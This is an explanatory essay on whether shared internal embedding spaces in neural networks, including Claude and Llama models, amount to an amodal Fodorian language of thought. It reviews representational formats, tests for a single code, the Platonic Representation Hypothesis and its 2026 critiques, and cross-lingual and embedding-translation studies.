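# Whether shared neural embedding spaces amount to an amodal language of thought

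## What is claimed when a neural network is said to have a language of thought?

The language of thought hypothesis, a proposal in the philosophy of mind, holds that thinking takes place in an inner system of representation built like a language, with word-like parts that combine by rule into sentence-like wholes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the idea its modern form in *The Language of Thought* (1975), as a hypothesis about minds. The phrase is now also used for something inside artificial neural networks. When a network receives the same meaning in English, in Chinese, as computer code or as a picture, its internal states are often alike at some stage of the processing. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, published by the AI company Anthropic in March 2025, describes such a stage in the company's language model Claude and borrows Fodor's phrase for it.

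Whether the phrase "language of thought" fits a neural network depends on what happens inside the network and on what someone who uses the phrase is committed to. We discuss the network first.

### How a transformer turns words and pictures into vectors

Claude, like most large language models, is a transformer. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. During training, the network learns a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them. This list is called a vector, or embedding, and can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

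Pictures need an extra step before a network can process them in the same sequence as text. A common method is to cut the image into small square patches and use a learned matrix to convert each patch into a vector as long as the token vectors. A colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels, for example, starts as 768 numbers, three for each pixel. Equal length does not mean that words and pictures share a code, though. A ten-digit telephone number and a ten-digit ISBN are equally long but belong to different numbering systems.

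The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's statement, a transformer has two basic components. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes information within each position. In outline, a layer changes the vector x at one position like this:

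new x = x + (what attention brings in from other positions) + (what the MLP computes)

When a prompt asks for the opposite of "small" and ends at an opening quotation mark, the vector at that last position starts as the embedding of a punctuation mark. By the middle layers, it carries the information that the prompt calls for an antonym. After the final layer, the network scores every token in its vocabulary and outputs a high-scoring one. Researchers use "embedding" loosely for the vectors at any of these stages. The "shared region" is the set of layers, or of directions in the vector space, where inputs with the same meaning get similar vectors even though they differ in language or kind.

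The usual measure of "similar" is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. Suppose a network with only two dimensions represents "small" as (3, 4) and the French "petit" as (4, 3). The products add to 12 + 12 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. A vector at right angles to "small", such as (−4, 3), has a cosine of 0 with it, and one that points the opposite way has a cosine of −1. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) doesn't change any of these cosines, because they depend only on the vectors' directions.

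A positive score is weaker evidence than it looks, because directions with opposite functions can also have one. In Claude, Lindsey and colleagues identified one group of directions that detect a request for an antonym and another that detect a request for a synonym. Every direction in one group has a positive inner product (the a · b of the formula) with every direction in the other, so they point partly the same way.

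### Anthropic's phrase and Fodor's hypothesis

Anthropic says, with some caution, that Claude "sometimes" thinks in "a conceptual space that is shared between languages", and takes this to suggest "a kind of universal 'language of thought.'" It gave Claude the same simple sentences in several languages and traced how much of the processing overlapped. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) extends the finding to models trained without a dominant language. Anthropic also concedes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

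Read literally, the statement is only that several languages share a space. It includes nothing about subjects and predicates, rules of combination or inference. A looser passage later in the same post describes a space where meanings exist and thinking can happen before translation into a particular language. This claim is stronger, but it also leaves open how the space is organised.

Fodor's hypothesis is about how thoughts are organised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of a thinker who has an inner word for whales and another for mammals, which combine into an inner sentence meaning that whales are mammals. This sentence plays one role when the thinker believes that whales are mammals and another when the thinker fears it. Thinking is a chain of operations on such sentences. For example, the thinker infers "Moby Dick is a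 mammal" from "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale". On Fodor's view, this step is a computation that depends on the form of the sentences, so the same operation would work equally well on sentences about tax law.

The inner language, which philosophers often call Mentalese, is distinct from every public language. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (Porot and Mandelbaum, 2025), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, compares it to the machine language of a computer or the formal languages of logic. Fodor argued that the inner and public languages are distinct because a child learning what "chair" means has to guess at the meaning and test the guess, and must frame the guess in some medium before having the word.

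The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* defines the core of the hypothesis as a combinatorial syntax, by which parts form wholes, and a compositional semantics, by which the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and their arrangement. The entry warns that the popular gloss, "sentences in the head", can mislead as well as help. For example, Mentalese, the proposed inner language, is not expected to have a pronunciation. Most defenders add that the inner sentences contain logical words such as "not" and "if", and many add that the operations on them resemble those of a classical computer, but the minimal version requires neither.

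Neither Mentalese nor Claude's shared region appears to belong to English, French or Chinese. But this isn't what makes Mentalese a language, since speakers of every language can use a street map too.

### Content, vehicle and format

Philosophers of mind distinguish a representation's *content*, which is what it is about, from its *vehicle*, which is what carries the content. Egan (2013) describes the vehicle as a physical state or structure with causal powers. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023), in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, add that the vehicle includes only the properties to which the system is sensitive. A map's vehicle includes its printed shapes and colours, for example, but not the type of paper. In a transformer, the vehicle is a vector, or some part or direction of one.

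*Format* is the kind of structure by which the vehicle represents. A photograph of Ursula von der Leyen and a verbal description of her face are about the same person, but the photograph is better for finding her in a crowd, and the description is better for pointing out a detail that people tend to miss. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a more exact example, comparing the phrase "a red dog" with a picture of a red dog. One can delete "red" from the phrase and keep the rest, but the picture has no separate part for redness to delete, because the same patch shows both the color and the dog's shape.

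Nobody can determine the format of a neural network's representations just by looking at them, because a list of several thousand numbers resembles neither a sentence nor a picture. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani distrust such comparisons with public symbols. They propose to identify a format by its computational profile, the constraints that determine which transformations a vehicle can undergo. Some philosophers instead sort formats by the kind of content, and others by the function that maps vehicles to contents. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's proposal suits networks well because it depends on how the network processes its representations, such as whether a later layer can act on the part for "red" and leave the part for "dog" unchanged.

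A modality is an input channel such as vision, hearing or text, and a representation can be amodal in content or in vehicle. It is amodal in content when its subject matter belongs to no one channel, so largeness qualifies but a particular shade of crimson does not. It is amodal in vehicle when the same internal state carries the content whichever channel the input used. Getting information through a channel does not make a representation modal, or every representation would be modal. A representation that several channels can trigger is multimodal but not necessarily amodal, because a multimodal system may keep a separate code for each channel. The English, French and Chinese prompts in Anthropic's study all came in as text, so the overlap between them does not show whether the model's representations are amodal in either sense.

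### Three claims in one phrase

With this vocabulary, "the network has a universal language of thought" comes apart into three claims:

1. The network represents the same content when the same meaning arrives in different languages or modalities.
2. It represents that content in one code.
3. That code is language-like.

Two representations can have the same content but use different codes. If one weather station in a town reports 10 degrees Celsius and another reports 50 degrees Fahrenheit, they represent the same temperature in two codes, even though a simple formula (multiply by 1.8, add 32) converts every Celsius reading to a Fahrenheit one. A thermostat built for Celsius but wired to the Fahrenheit station would interpret the 50 as 50 degrees Celsius and turn on the air conditioning, although the air is cool. The thermostat is what philosophers call a consumer, a later process that reads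 a representation and acts on it. The difference between one code and two matters because it affects what consumers do.

A shared code also need not have language-like structure. On ships of all nations, the single signal flag for the letter J means that the vessel is on fire and has dangerous cargo on board. The message is complex, but no part of the flag stands for the fire or the cargo. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor himself insisted that a thought's having complex content does not entail that the mental state has parts. His hypothesis is the further claim that the mental state does have parts.

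A network could work like the flag, assigning one vector to "cats chase dogs" and an unrelated vector to "dogs chase cats", and giving each sentence the same vector in every language. Translations would then overlap perfectly on any measure. But the two vectors would share no part that stood for cats, and the network would have no vector for a new sentence. Language-like structure can also occur without sharing. A network that used one sentence-like code for French and another for Chinese would have two languages of thought instead of a universal one.

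Researchers do not always make these distinctions. Lindsey and colleagues reason that if the same internal components respond to translations of a text but not to unrelated texts, the model must represent the input in "a format that is unified across languages". The overlap is evidence about whether there is one code, but it does not determine that code's format in the philosophers' sense.

### What it takes to show that a network represents something

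Even the claim about content takes more than a resemblance between vectors. As Yetman (2025) complains in *Representation in large language models*, machine learning researchers call almost any state between input and output a representation. Yetman proposes four conditions that are jointly enough for a state R in a system S to represent a feature z:

- R carries information about z.
- S can exploit that information.
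- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the surroundings.
- R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

"Information" here is mutual information, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z), where H measures how widely probability is spread over a variable's possible states. If knowing z does not narrow down R, the two terms are equal and the information is zero. The remaining conditions exclude information that makes no difference. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but it does not represent them for someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk. Cosine similarity provides evidence about the first condition but little about the others.

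Yetman argues that language models do rely on representations in some cases. One of his examples is Othello-GPT, a network that other researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Even when they withheld a quarter of the game tree from its training data, it made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, which a memorised table of moves could hardly explain. But good performance alone does not prove that the network relies on representations. A driver who reaches a school by a route she has never taken may have a map in her head, or she may have tried every street. Testing for a representation requires altering the internal state and seeing whether the behaviour changes in a way that fits its supposed content.

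The most direct way to do that with a network is activation patching, in which researchers save the internal state from a run on one input and substitute it for the corresponding state in a run on another. If the output changes in the way they would expect from the saved state's content, that state helps cause the answer.

A feature is a direction in the network's internal space that responds to one recognisable concept. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits vectors into a few active parts. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a related tool, with 30 million features, to study Claude. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model's answer for the capital of the state containing Dallas changed from Austin to Sacramento.

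With the logit lens, researchers take the vector from a middle layer and apply the network's final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The result is always a ranking of tokens, so an English word at the top shows that the vector produces a higher score for that word than for any other. A state that belongs to no language could produce the same ranking.

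## What separates one shared code from several codes with matched coordinates?

Two neural codes can differ as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, with the same content in different numbers. Suppose that two small networks each represent a dog, a cat and a car by a vector of two numbers:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| cat | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| car | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

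Code B is code A rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise. Rotating all the points together does not change the angles between them, so both codes give a cosine of 0.8 for dog and cat, 0 for dog and car, and −0.6 for cat and car. Someone who knew only these similarities could not tell the two codes apart.

But (1, 0) represents a dog in A and a car in B. Suppose network A contains a consumer that classifies a vector as an animal if its first coordinate is above 0.5. A's vectors for dog, cat and car have first coordinates of 1, 0.8 and 0, so the consumer classifies all three correctly. B's have first coordinates of 0, −0.6 and 1, so it classifies the car as an animal but not the dog or the cat. The two codes have matched coordinates, meaning a mapping (here, the turn) carries each point of one code to the point with the same content in the other. Neither code can replace the other without that mapping.

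Training does little to favour A over B. Suppose the next layer multiplies the vector x by a matrix W. If R is the turn and R⁻¹ is the turn back, a second network can have Rx in place of x and WR⁻¹ in place of W, and its output will be identical:

(WR⁻¹)(Rx) = Wx

Real networks also operate on single coordinates, for instance by setting negative numbers to zero, so not every turn leaves the network's output unchanged. But the problem is common in practice. An autoencoder is a network with an encoder that compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes an autoencoder that compresses handwritten digits into two numbers, as in the example. Training it several times from scratch gives a different arrangement of the digits each time.

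A decoder is a consumer of a code, and it fails on vectors from another training run. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022), Moschella and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders five times and connected the encoder from one run to the decoder from another. The rebuilt images were wrong, though with one type of autoencoder they were still meaningful, much as a decoder for code A would draw a recognizable dog when given code B's vector for a car.

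Moschella and colleagues fixed this by describing each input through its similarities to a few reference inputs, called anchors. With the dog and the car as anchors, the cat becomes (0.8, −0.6) in both code A and code B. When the networks used these relative coordinates throughout training, encoders and decoders from different runs worked together, with errors up to a hundred times smaller than before. This produces one code, but it replaces the coordinates each network would otherwise have learned, and someone has to supply anchors that correspond.

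Researchers often compare networks by their internal similarities alone. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to compare computer models with recordings of brain activity, but nobody knows which unit of a model corresponds to which recorded cell. They avoided this problem by comparing the pattern of similarities in one system with the pattern in the other. However, this method discards the only difference between codes A and B. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that researchers who use it to compare deep networks with primate vision can draw wrong conclusions about mechanism.

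### Four tests for a single code

The simplest test is to compute the cosine similarity between the two sources' vectors for the same item, without first fitting any mapping. The cosine between A's dog and B's dog is 0, as it is for the cats and the cars. Another test is to find the vector in B nearest to each vector in A. The nearest is always B's car, so the match is correct for one item in three, the same rate as guessing.

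However, two vectors can have a high cosine even if a consumer treats them differently, or a low cosine even if it treats them alike. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but a consumer that reads the second coordinate gets opposite values from them. If all of a network's vectors have a large component in common, even unrelated items will have high cosines, so researchers need to compare matching pairs with mismatched ones. The vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of only 0.1. But if the first coordinate records that the input is about a dog and the other two record whether it came in English or French, a consumer that reads only the first treats both vectors alike. Direct similarity shows whether two sources use the same coordinates overall, but not whether they share the coordinates that a given consumer reads.

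An interchangeability test addresses this by replacing a vector from one source with a vector from the other and checking whether downstream consumers respond as they should. The usual method is activation patching, which researchers have used to make such swaps between languages inside a single language model. The reasoning also applies to brains. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) point out that experimenters can manipulate neural activity to test whether downstream neurons use the information in it.

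If swapping in a vector from another language leaves the answer unchanged, that is weak evidence of a shared code, because the network might not be using the vector. Suppose a model is answering a French question about a dog. If the code is shared, the answer should still be about a dog when researchers insert the "dog" vector from an English run, and it should switch to a car when they insert the English "car" vector. This result holds only for the parts of the network that used the vector to produce that answer.

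Another approach is to trace which later components respond to both kinds of input. Finding such components suggests a shared code but does not guarantee one, because a single component can read two different codes. Suppose a network has four coordinates and puts code A in the first two and code B in the last two, so that the dog is (1, 0, 0, 0) from one source and (0, 0, 0, 1) from the other. A component that adds the first and fourth coordinates gets 1 for the dog, 0.8 for the cat and 0 for the car from either source. It would also pass a swapping test, although the two codes have no coordinate in common.

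Researchers could test for the difference by training a new consumer on A's vectors alone, say to pick out vehicles by a negative second coordinate, and then running it on B's vectors without further training. It would work in a network with one code but fail in the four-coordinate network, where the second coordinate is always 0 when the input comes from B. This is a stricter form of interchangeability, and it comes closest to what "one code" ought to mean, because it covers consumers that training has not already adapted to both sources.

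If English and French pass through one code that hardly separates alligators from crocodiles, the network should confuse the two animals in both languages. Separate codes with matched coordinates can also produce matching errors. Dog and cat lie close together in both A and B, so a little random noise would lead to the same confusion in either network. Researchers can learn more by disrupting a direction in the network that matters for English and checking whether the same mistakes appear in French. Disrupting a coordinate in network A has no effect on network B, so if a disruption inside a single network causes matching errors in both languages, the two languages depend on something in common. This could be a bilingual consumer instead of a shared code.

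### Does a cheap translation make two codes one?

One could object that the difference between A and B is trivial. The turn is reversible, so it loses no information. Any layer that begins by multiplying its input by a matrix can absorb the turn into its weights, and the "animal" consumer would work on code B if it read the second coordinate instead of the first. On this view, A and B are one code with its axes labelled differently.

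A consumer that receives vectors from both A and B needs to know which source each vector came from. The vector (1, 0) means a dog if it came from A and can stay as it is, but if it came from B it means a car and has to be converted to (0, −1), A's vector for a car. In the same way, the thermostat in the earlier example could use a reading of 50 only with the scale attached. A system that must keep track of a vector's source to interpret it has two codes, however easy the conversion is.

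A fitted mapping can also create the agreement it appears to reveal. A linear map between vectors of 768 numbers has 768 × 768 = 589,824 adjustable entries. It can map any 768 linearly independent vectors (vectors none of which is a weighted sum of the others) exactly onto any 768 targets, including random ones. Since a map can succeed on the pairs used to fit it even when the codes are unrelated, only success on new pairs shows that both codes arrange their contents in similar ways.

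Where the translation takes place matters more than whether it is linear or takes little computation. If a network has a layer that turns B's vectors into A's before any downstream component uses them, it has one code from that layer on, and the direct tests will detect it there. If the translation happens only in the researcher's software, the network still has two codes.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

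Separately trained networks are a clear example of codes that can match without being shared. No computation in one network takes the other's vectors as input, so however closely their codes match, the networks do not share a code in the sense that matters for the computations that use those vectors.

The best-known claim about such agreement comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that networks with different training data, objectives and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks recover more and more of the world that produced both. Huh and colleagues expected convergence to increase with scale because fewer representations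 work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and training favours simple solutions.

They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world. It concerns networks that learn to distinguish observations close together in time from observations picked at random. Training of this kind pushes the inner product of two vectors towards a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

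f(a) · f(b) ≈ log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

Here f(a) is the network's vector for observation a, and P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If a and b each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with a probability of 0.05, the ratio is 0.05/(0.1 × 0.1) = 5, so they occur together five times as often as they would by chance. If every event in the world has exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either, then two pictures occur together as often as their captions do. An image network and a text network therefore arrive at the same table of inner products, called a kernel.

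Even in the idealised world, the argument does not establish a common code. Huh and colleagues define alignment as similarity between kernels, which consist of inner products. Any rotation R preserves these, since Rf(a) · Rf(b) = f(a) · f(b). Codes A and B therefore have exactly the same kernel, so two networks could converge perfectly by this standard and still be unable to use each other's vectors.

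*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* acknowledges that it is also unrealistic to assume one picture and one caption per event. Language may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". The paper suggests that the information shared by the two inputs limits how closely their representations can align. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions brought text vectors into closer agreement with image vectors.

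Huh and colleagues drew their main evidence from real networks. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another. To compare vision with language, they used Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten closest images in a vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten images. Better language models agreed more with vision models on this measure, called mutual nearest neighbours, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Chance level was about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 was strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain.

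They also cite experiments in which researchers joined networks together. Lenc and Vedaldi connected the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a learned layer, which multiplied the first network's vectors by a matrix and added a constant. The combined network still performed well. Others found that a single linear projection could connect a vision model to a language model well enough to caption images. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls this technique, model stitching, a rigorous test of functional interchangeability, but that is true only if the connection needs no training. When the connecting layer is learned, the experiment shows that a translation between the networks exists and that the second network can use the result.

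Some objections to the hypothesis are philosophical. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different embeddings share a semantic structure, but argues that the endpoint proposed by Huh and colleagues is not a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis has no criterion for what gives a representation its content and so risks mistaking spurious correlations for representation. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that such a criterion is necessary because structural correspondences are everywhere. For Williams, as for Yetman, what matters is whether the system exploits them.

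### How much do image and text models agree?

The other objections are empirical, and several groups published them in 2026. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) noted that Huh and colleagues had compared images and text on only 1,024 image–caption pairs. With so few pairs, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may include any vehicle, so an image model and a text model can agree for lack of closer alternatives. In a collection of millions, the two models might reasonably choose different neighbours. The image model might find a car in the same pose, while the text model finds a caption about the same make of car.

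Koepke and colleagues tested this with DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model. They kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and searched for neighbours in larger and larger collections:

| Neighbours compared | Agreement, 1,024 pairs | Agreement, 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nearest | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 nearest | 0.058 | 0.001 |

The larger collection alone does not explain the decline. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 when the collection grew to a million or 15 million items. Image–text agreement also held steady when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection. So image and text models agree on broad neighbourhoods, such as which items are vehicles, but they mostly disagree about which items are closest.

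The link between capability and alignment has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, including newer ones. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average would have. On two measures closer to ordinary language modelling, the trend partly continued.

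Image and text models may agree imperfectly because captions leave out too much of what is in a picture, as Huh and colleagues suggested. Koepke and colleagues tested this with photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories, and machine-written captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains levelled off by 100 to 250 words. Image–text agreement stayed at 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models on a measure that compares the full rank order of distances between items. It was 83–92% on a coarser measure, dominated by the few directions in which the vectors vary most. Missing detail in captions therefore explains only part of the gap, and the two kinds of model also organise the detail differently.

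*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) raised a different problem. Common similarity scores rise with model size even when the models' representations are unrelated. One reason is that global measures, which take all the vectors into account at once, give unrelated vectors a score above zero. This chance score grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of samples, so larger models, which have longer vectors, start from a higher baseline. The other reason is that researchers tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. If one model has 24 layers and the other has 32, that makes 768 comparisons, and the highest score found by chance usually rises with the number of comparisons.

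To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and reran the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They repeated this many times and took as a threshold, c, the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded. The calibrated score is then

calibrated score = (observed score − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, for example, becomes 0.15/0.75 = 0.20.

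Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, again with 1,024 image–caption pairs. It reduced the correlation between the language models' capability and scores on linear CKA, a standard global measure of similarity, from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The evidence for growing global similarity therefore largely disappeared, while the evidence for shared neighbourhoods survived. They proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, under which networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart items are.

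The apparent contradiction with Koepke and colleagues, who found that agreement breaks down in smaller neighbourhoods, is mostly a difference of scale. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, which is the broad kind of neighbourhood in which Koepke and colleagues also found stable agreement.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that "local versus global" was the wrong contrast. The neighbourhood measure is local, but it also ignores distances and records only which items are related, while the global measures use the distances or similarities themselves. To separate these two differences, the researchers used a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023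 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees.

On the same benchmark of 1,024 pairs, again with 204 pairs of models, global agreement of this kind survived calibration and rose with capability. It also tracked the neighbourhood score closely, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues then required the distances to agree as well. They gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that shrinks as the two models' distances diverge:

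weight = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

D₁ and D₂ are the distances in the two models, rescaled to a common unit. A smaller τ makes the requirement stricter. The second column of the table gives the weight for two distances that differ by 10%. The other columns give the share of the original score that remained, on average, in You et al.'s results.

| τ | Weight for a 10% difference | Neighbourhood score that remains | Spanning-tree score that remains |
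|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable, since a stricter rule can only lower the score. The more informative result is that the rise with model capability also flattened out, for both neighbourhoods and the spanning tree. You et al. found the same pattern between video and text models. On this evidence, networks are converging on which things are related, but much less on how closely they are related. But the benchmark is the small one that Koepke et al. criticised, so the spanning-tree result may also depend on coarse categories.

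Codes A and B would keep 100% of their score at every value of τ, because their distances agree exactly. The image and text models in these studies match much less closely, so even calling their coordinates matched is an overstatement.

### Translation between text embedding spaces

Separately trained text models match better. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built vec2vec, which translates between models that turn a whole passage of text into one vector. Unusually, it learns without paired examples. It trains on a million vectors from one model and a million from another, computed from different passages.

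The three-point example shows how this can work. Suppose someone has the vectors of codes A and B without the labels. In each code, one pair has a cosine of 0.8, one has a cosine of 0 and one has a cosine of −0.6. Only the dog belongs to both of the first two pairs, so they can find it in each code and then work out the other two items. A million points have a far more distinctive shape than three. If two models arrange their passages in similar shapes, the shapes alone may determine the translation.

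The translator has its own intermediate space. It converts each model's vectors into that space and then into the other model's space. Its training rewards translations that a second network cannot tell apart from the target model's real vectors. It also requires that a vector be unchanged after it is translated to the other space and back, and that translation preserve the similarities between passages.

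Jha and colleagues tested the result on new passages in batches of 8,192. For each passage, they measured the cosine between the translated vector and the vector the target model produces, and the rank of that correct vector among all 8,192. A rank of 1 is perfect, and chance is about 4,096. For comparison, they took the same measurements with the untranslated vectors, which amounts to the direct similarity test.

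| From → to | Base networks | Cosine before | Rank before | Cosine after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE → GTR | BERT, T5 | 0.04 | 4,084 | 0.75 | 2.6 |
| Granite → Stella | RoBERTa, BERT | 0.01 | 4,208 | 0.79 | 1.1 |
| Stella → E5 | both BERT | 0.38 | 1.03 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| GTE → E5 | both BERT | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 5.2 |

The first two rows resemble codes A and B. Without translation, the models' vectors for the same passage are nearly at right angles, and the correct vector ranks no better than chance. After translation, the correct vector is usually the closest. The models therefore represent much of the same content in a similar arrangement, but their coordinates do not match, so a consumer built for one would fail on the other.

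In each of the last two rows, both models use BERT as their base network, and their vectors are largely compatible from the start, probably because they inherited coordinates from that base. The result for Stella and E5 also shows why a cosine should be compared with those for the other vectors. Their cosine was only 0.38, but the correct vector was still the nearest in 99% of cases because the others were further away.

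The translated vectors preserve a good deal of content. Jha and colleagues applied a general-purpose method for reconstructing text from embeddings and, for the best pairs of models, recovered some information from up to 80% of 50 sampled emails, as judged by GPT-4o. They present this as a security risk, since someone who steals a database of vectors could learn about the documents without access to the model that produced them.

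Jha and colleagues describe the intermediate space as a "universal language of text encoders" and see their results as support for a stronger Platonic hypothesis, restricted to models with the same objective and modality. The results do support a common arrangement of content, but the results don't show that the models share a language. Jha and colleagues created the intermediate space by training the translator, and none of the original models uses it.

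Finding the translation is also difficult. When Jha and colleagues removed any one of several parts of the training procedure, the GTE-to-GTR translator did little better than chance. When trained on 10,000 GTE vectors instead of a million, the translator ranked the correct vector first only 1% of the time, but with 50,000 it did so 81% of the time. Training was also unstable, so they ran it from several starting points and kept the best result. Dar's *mini-vec2vec* (2025) pursues the same goal with linear transformations alone.

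The match is also weaker on material unlike the search queries and Wikipedia passages the translators were trained on. When vec2vec translated from GTE to GTR, it ranked the correct vector first for 95% of tweets but only 12% of medical records, although the records were also a harder test, with 8,192 candidates instead of 800. When it translated into the space of CLIP, a model trained on images together with text, it found the right vector 35% of the time from Granite and almost never from GTE. All of these tests used text, so they do not show whether vec2vec could translate a sentence into the vector for a picture, and in models like CLIP the picture vectors lie some distance from the text vectors.

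## Do different languages run through one code inside a language model?

Separately trained networks never use each other's vectors, but a single language model passes English and Chinese text through the same layers. The model could still keep a separate code for each language, or convert both languages into one code that its later layers use.

Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, found an early clue by giving short tasks, such as translating the French "fleur" into Chinese, to Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta had trained mostly on English. When they applied the logit lens at each layer, the top-scoring tokens in the middle layers tended to be English, such as "flower", even though neither the French word nor the Chinese answer is English. Chinese tokens scored highest only in the final layers.

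These were single-word tasks in a fixed template, and all the models belonged to one family. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) used ordinary sentences and a wider range of models. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a hub in the brain's temporal lobe combines information from separate regions for sight, hearing and so on. Wu and colleagues proposed that language models learn a similar hub, and they looked for it using several languages, arithmetic, code, images and sounds.

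### Similar vectors for translations

Wu and colleagues began with 5,260 English sentences and professional Chinese translations of them. They ran both versions through Llama-2 and Llama-3, which were trained mostly on English text; Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese; and BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mixture. At each layer, they took the vector at the last token of each sentence and computed its cosine similarity with the vector for the translation. They then subtracted the average cosine similarity between sentences that were not translations of each other.

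The difference was positive in all four models and largest in the middle layers. This is the direct similarity test, with the necessary baseline and no fitted mapping. The same calculation gives exactly zero for codes A and B in the earlier example. So the models do not keep English and Chinese in two unrelated sets of coordinates. The result does not show how much of the vector the two languages share, or whether later layers use the shared part.

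Wu and colleagues cut off 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages partway and gave them to Llama-3. At each layer, they used the logit lens to compare the score of the Chinese token that came next with that of its English translation. If a passage broke off after the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to", they would compare the Chinese for "write" with the English "write". In the early layers, neither token scored better than chance. From layer 17 to layer 31 of the model's 32 layers, the English token scored substantially higher.

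### Steering with English words

Even if Chinese text produces vectors that resemble English ones, the model may not use the resemblance. Wu and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a vector to the network's internal state to push its output in some direction. They took the difference between the vectors for "Good" and "Bad" at a middle layer and added a multiple of it while Llama-3 processed the openings of 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. Another model then rated the sentiment of the continuations.

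The English pair worked about as well as "Bueno" and "Malo" did for Spanish or the equivalent pair did for Chinese, and sometimes better. The continuations stayed about as fluent and relevant as before. This is evidence that the pairs are interchangeable, since the English difference affected the later layers as a Spanish or Chinese one would have. But it covers only one coarse contrast, and two languages could share a direction for good and bad while having unrelated codes for dogs and cats.

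The arithmetic experiments involve more exact contents. Llama's vectors for "5+3" and "five plus three" are similar, which is unsurprising because the vectors for "5" and "five" are already close before the first layer. Wu and colleagues also compared 13,293 pairs of expressions that have the same value but different numbers, such as "5+3" and "two plus six". The vectors in these pairs were more similar than those in 1.2 million pairs with different values. A network that only matched digits to number words would not show this pattern.

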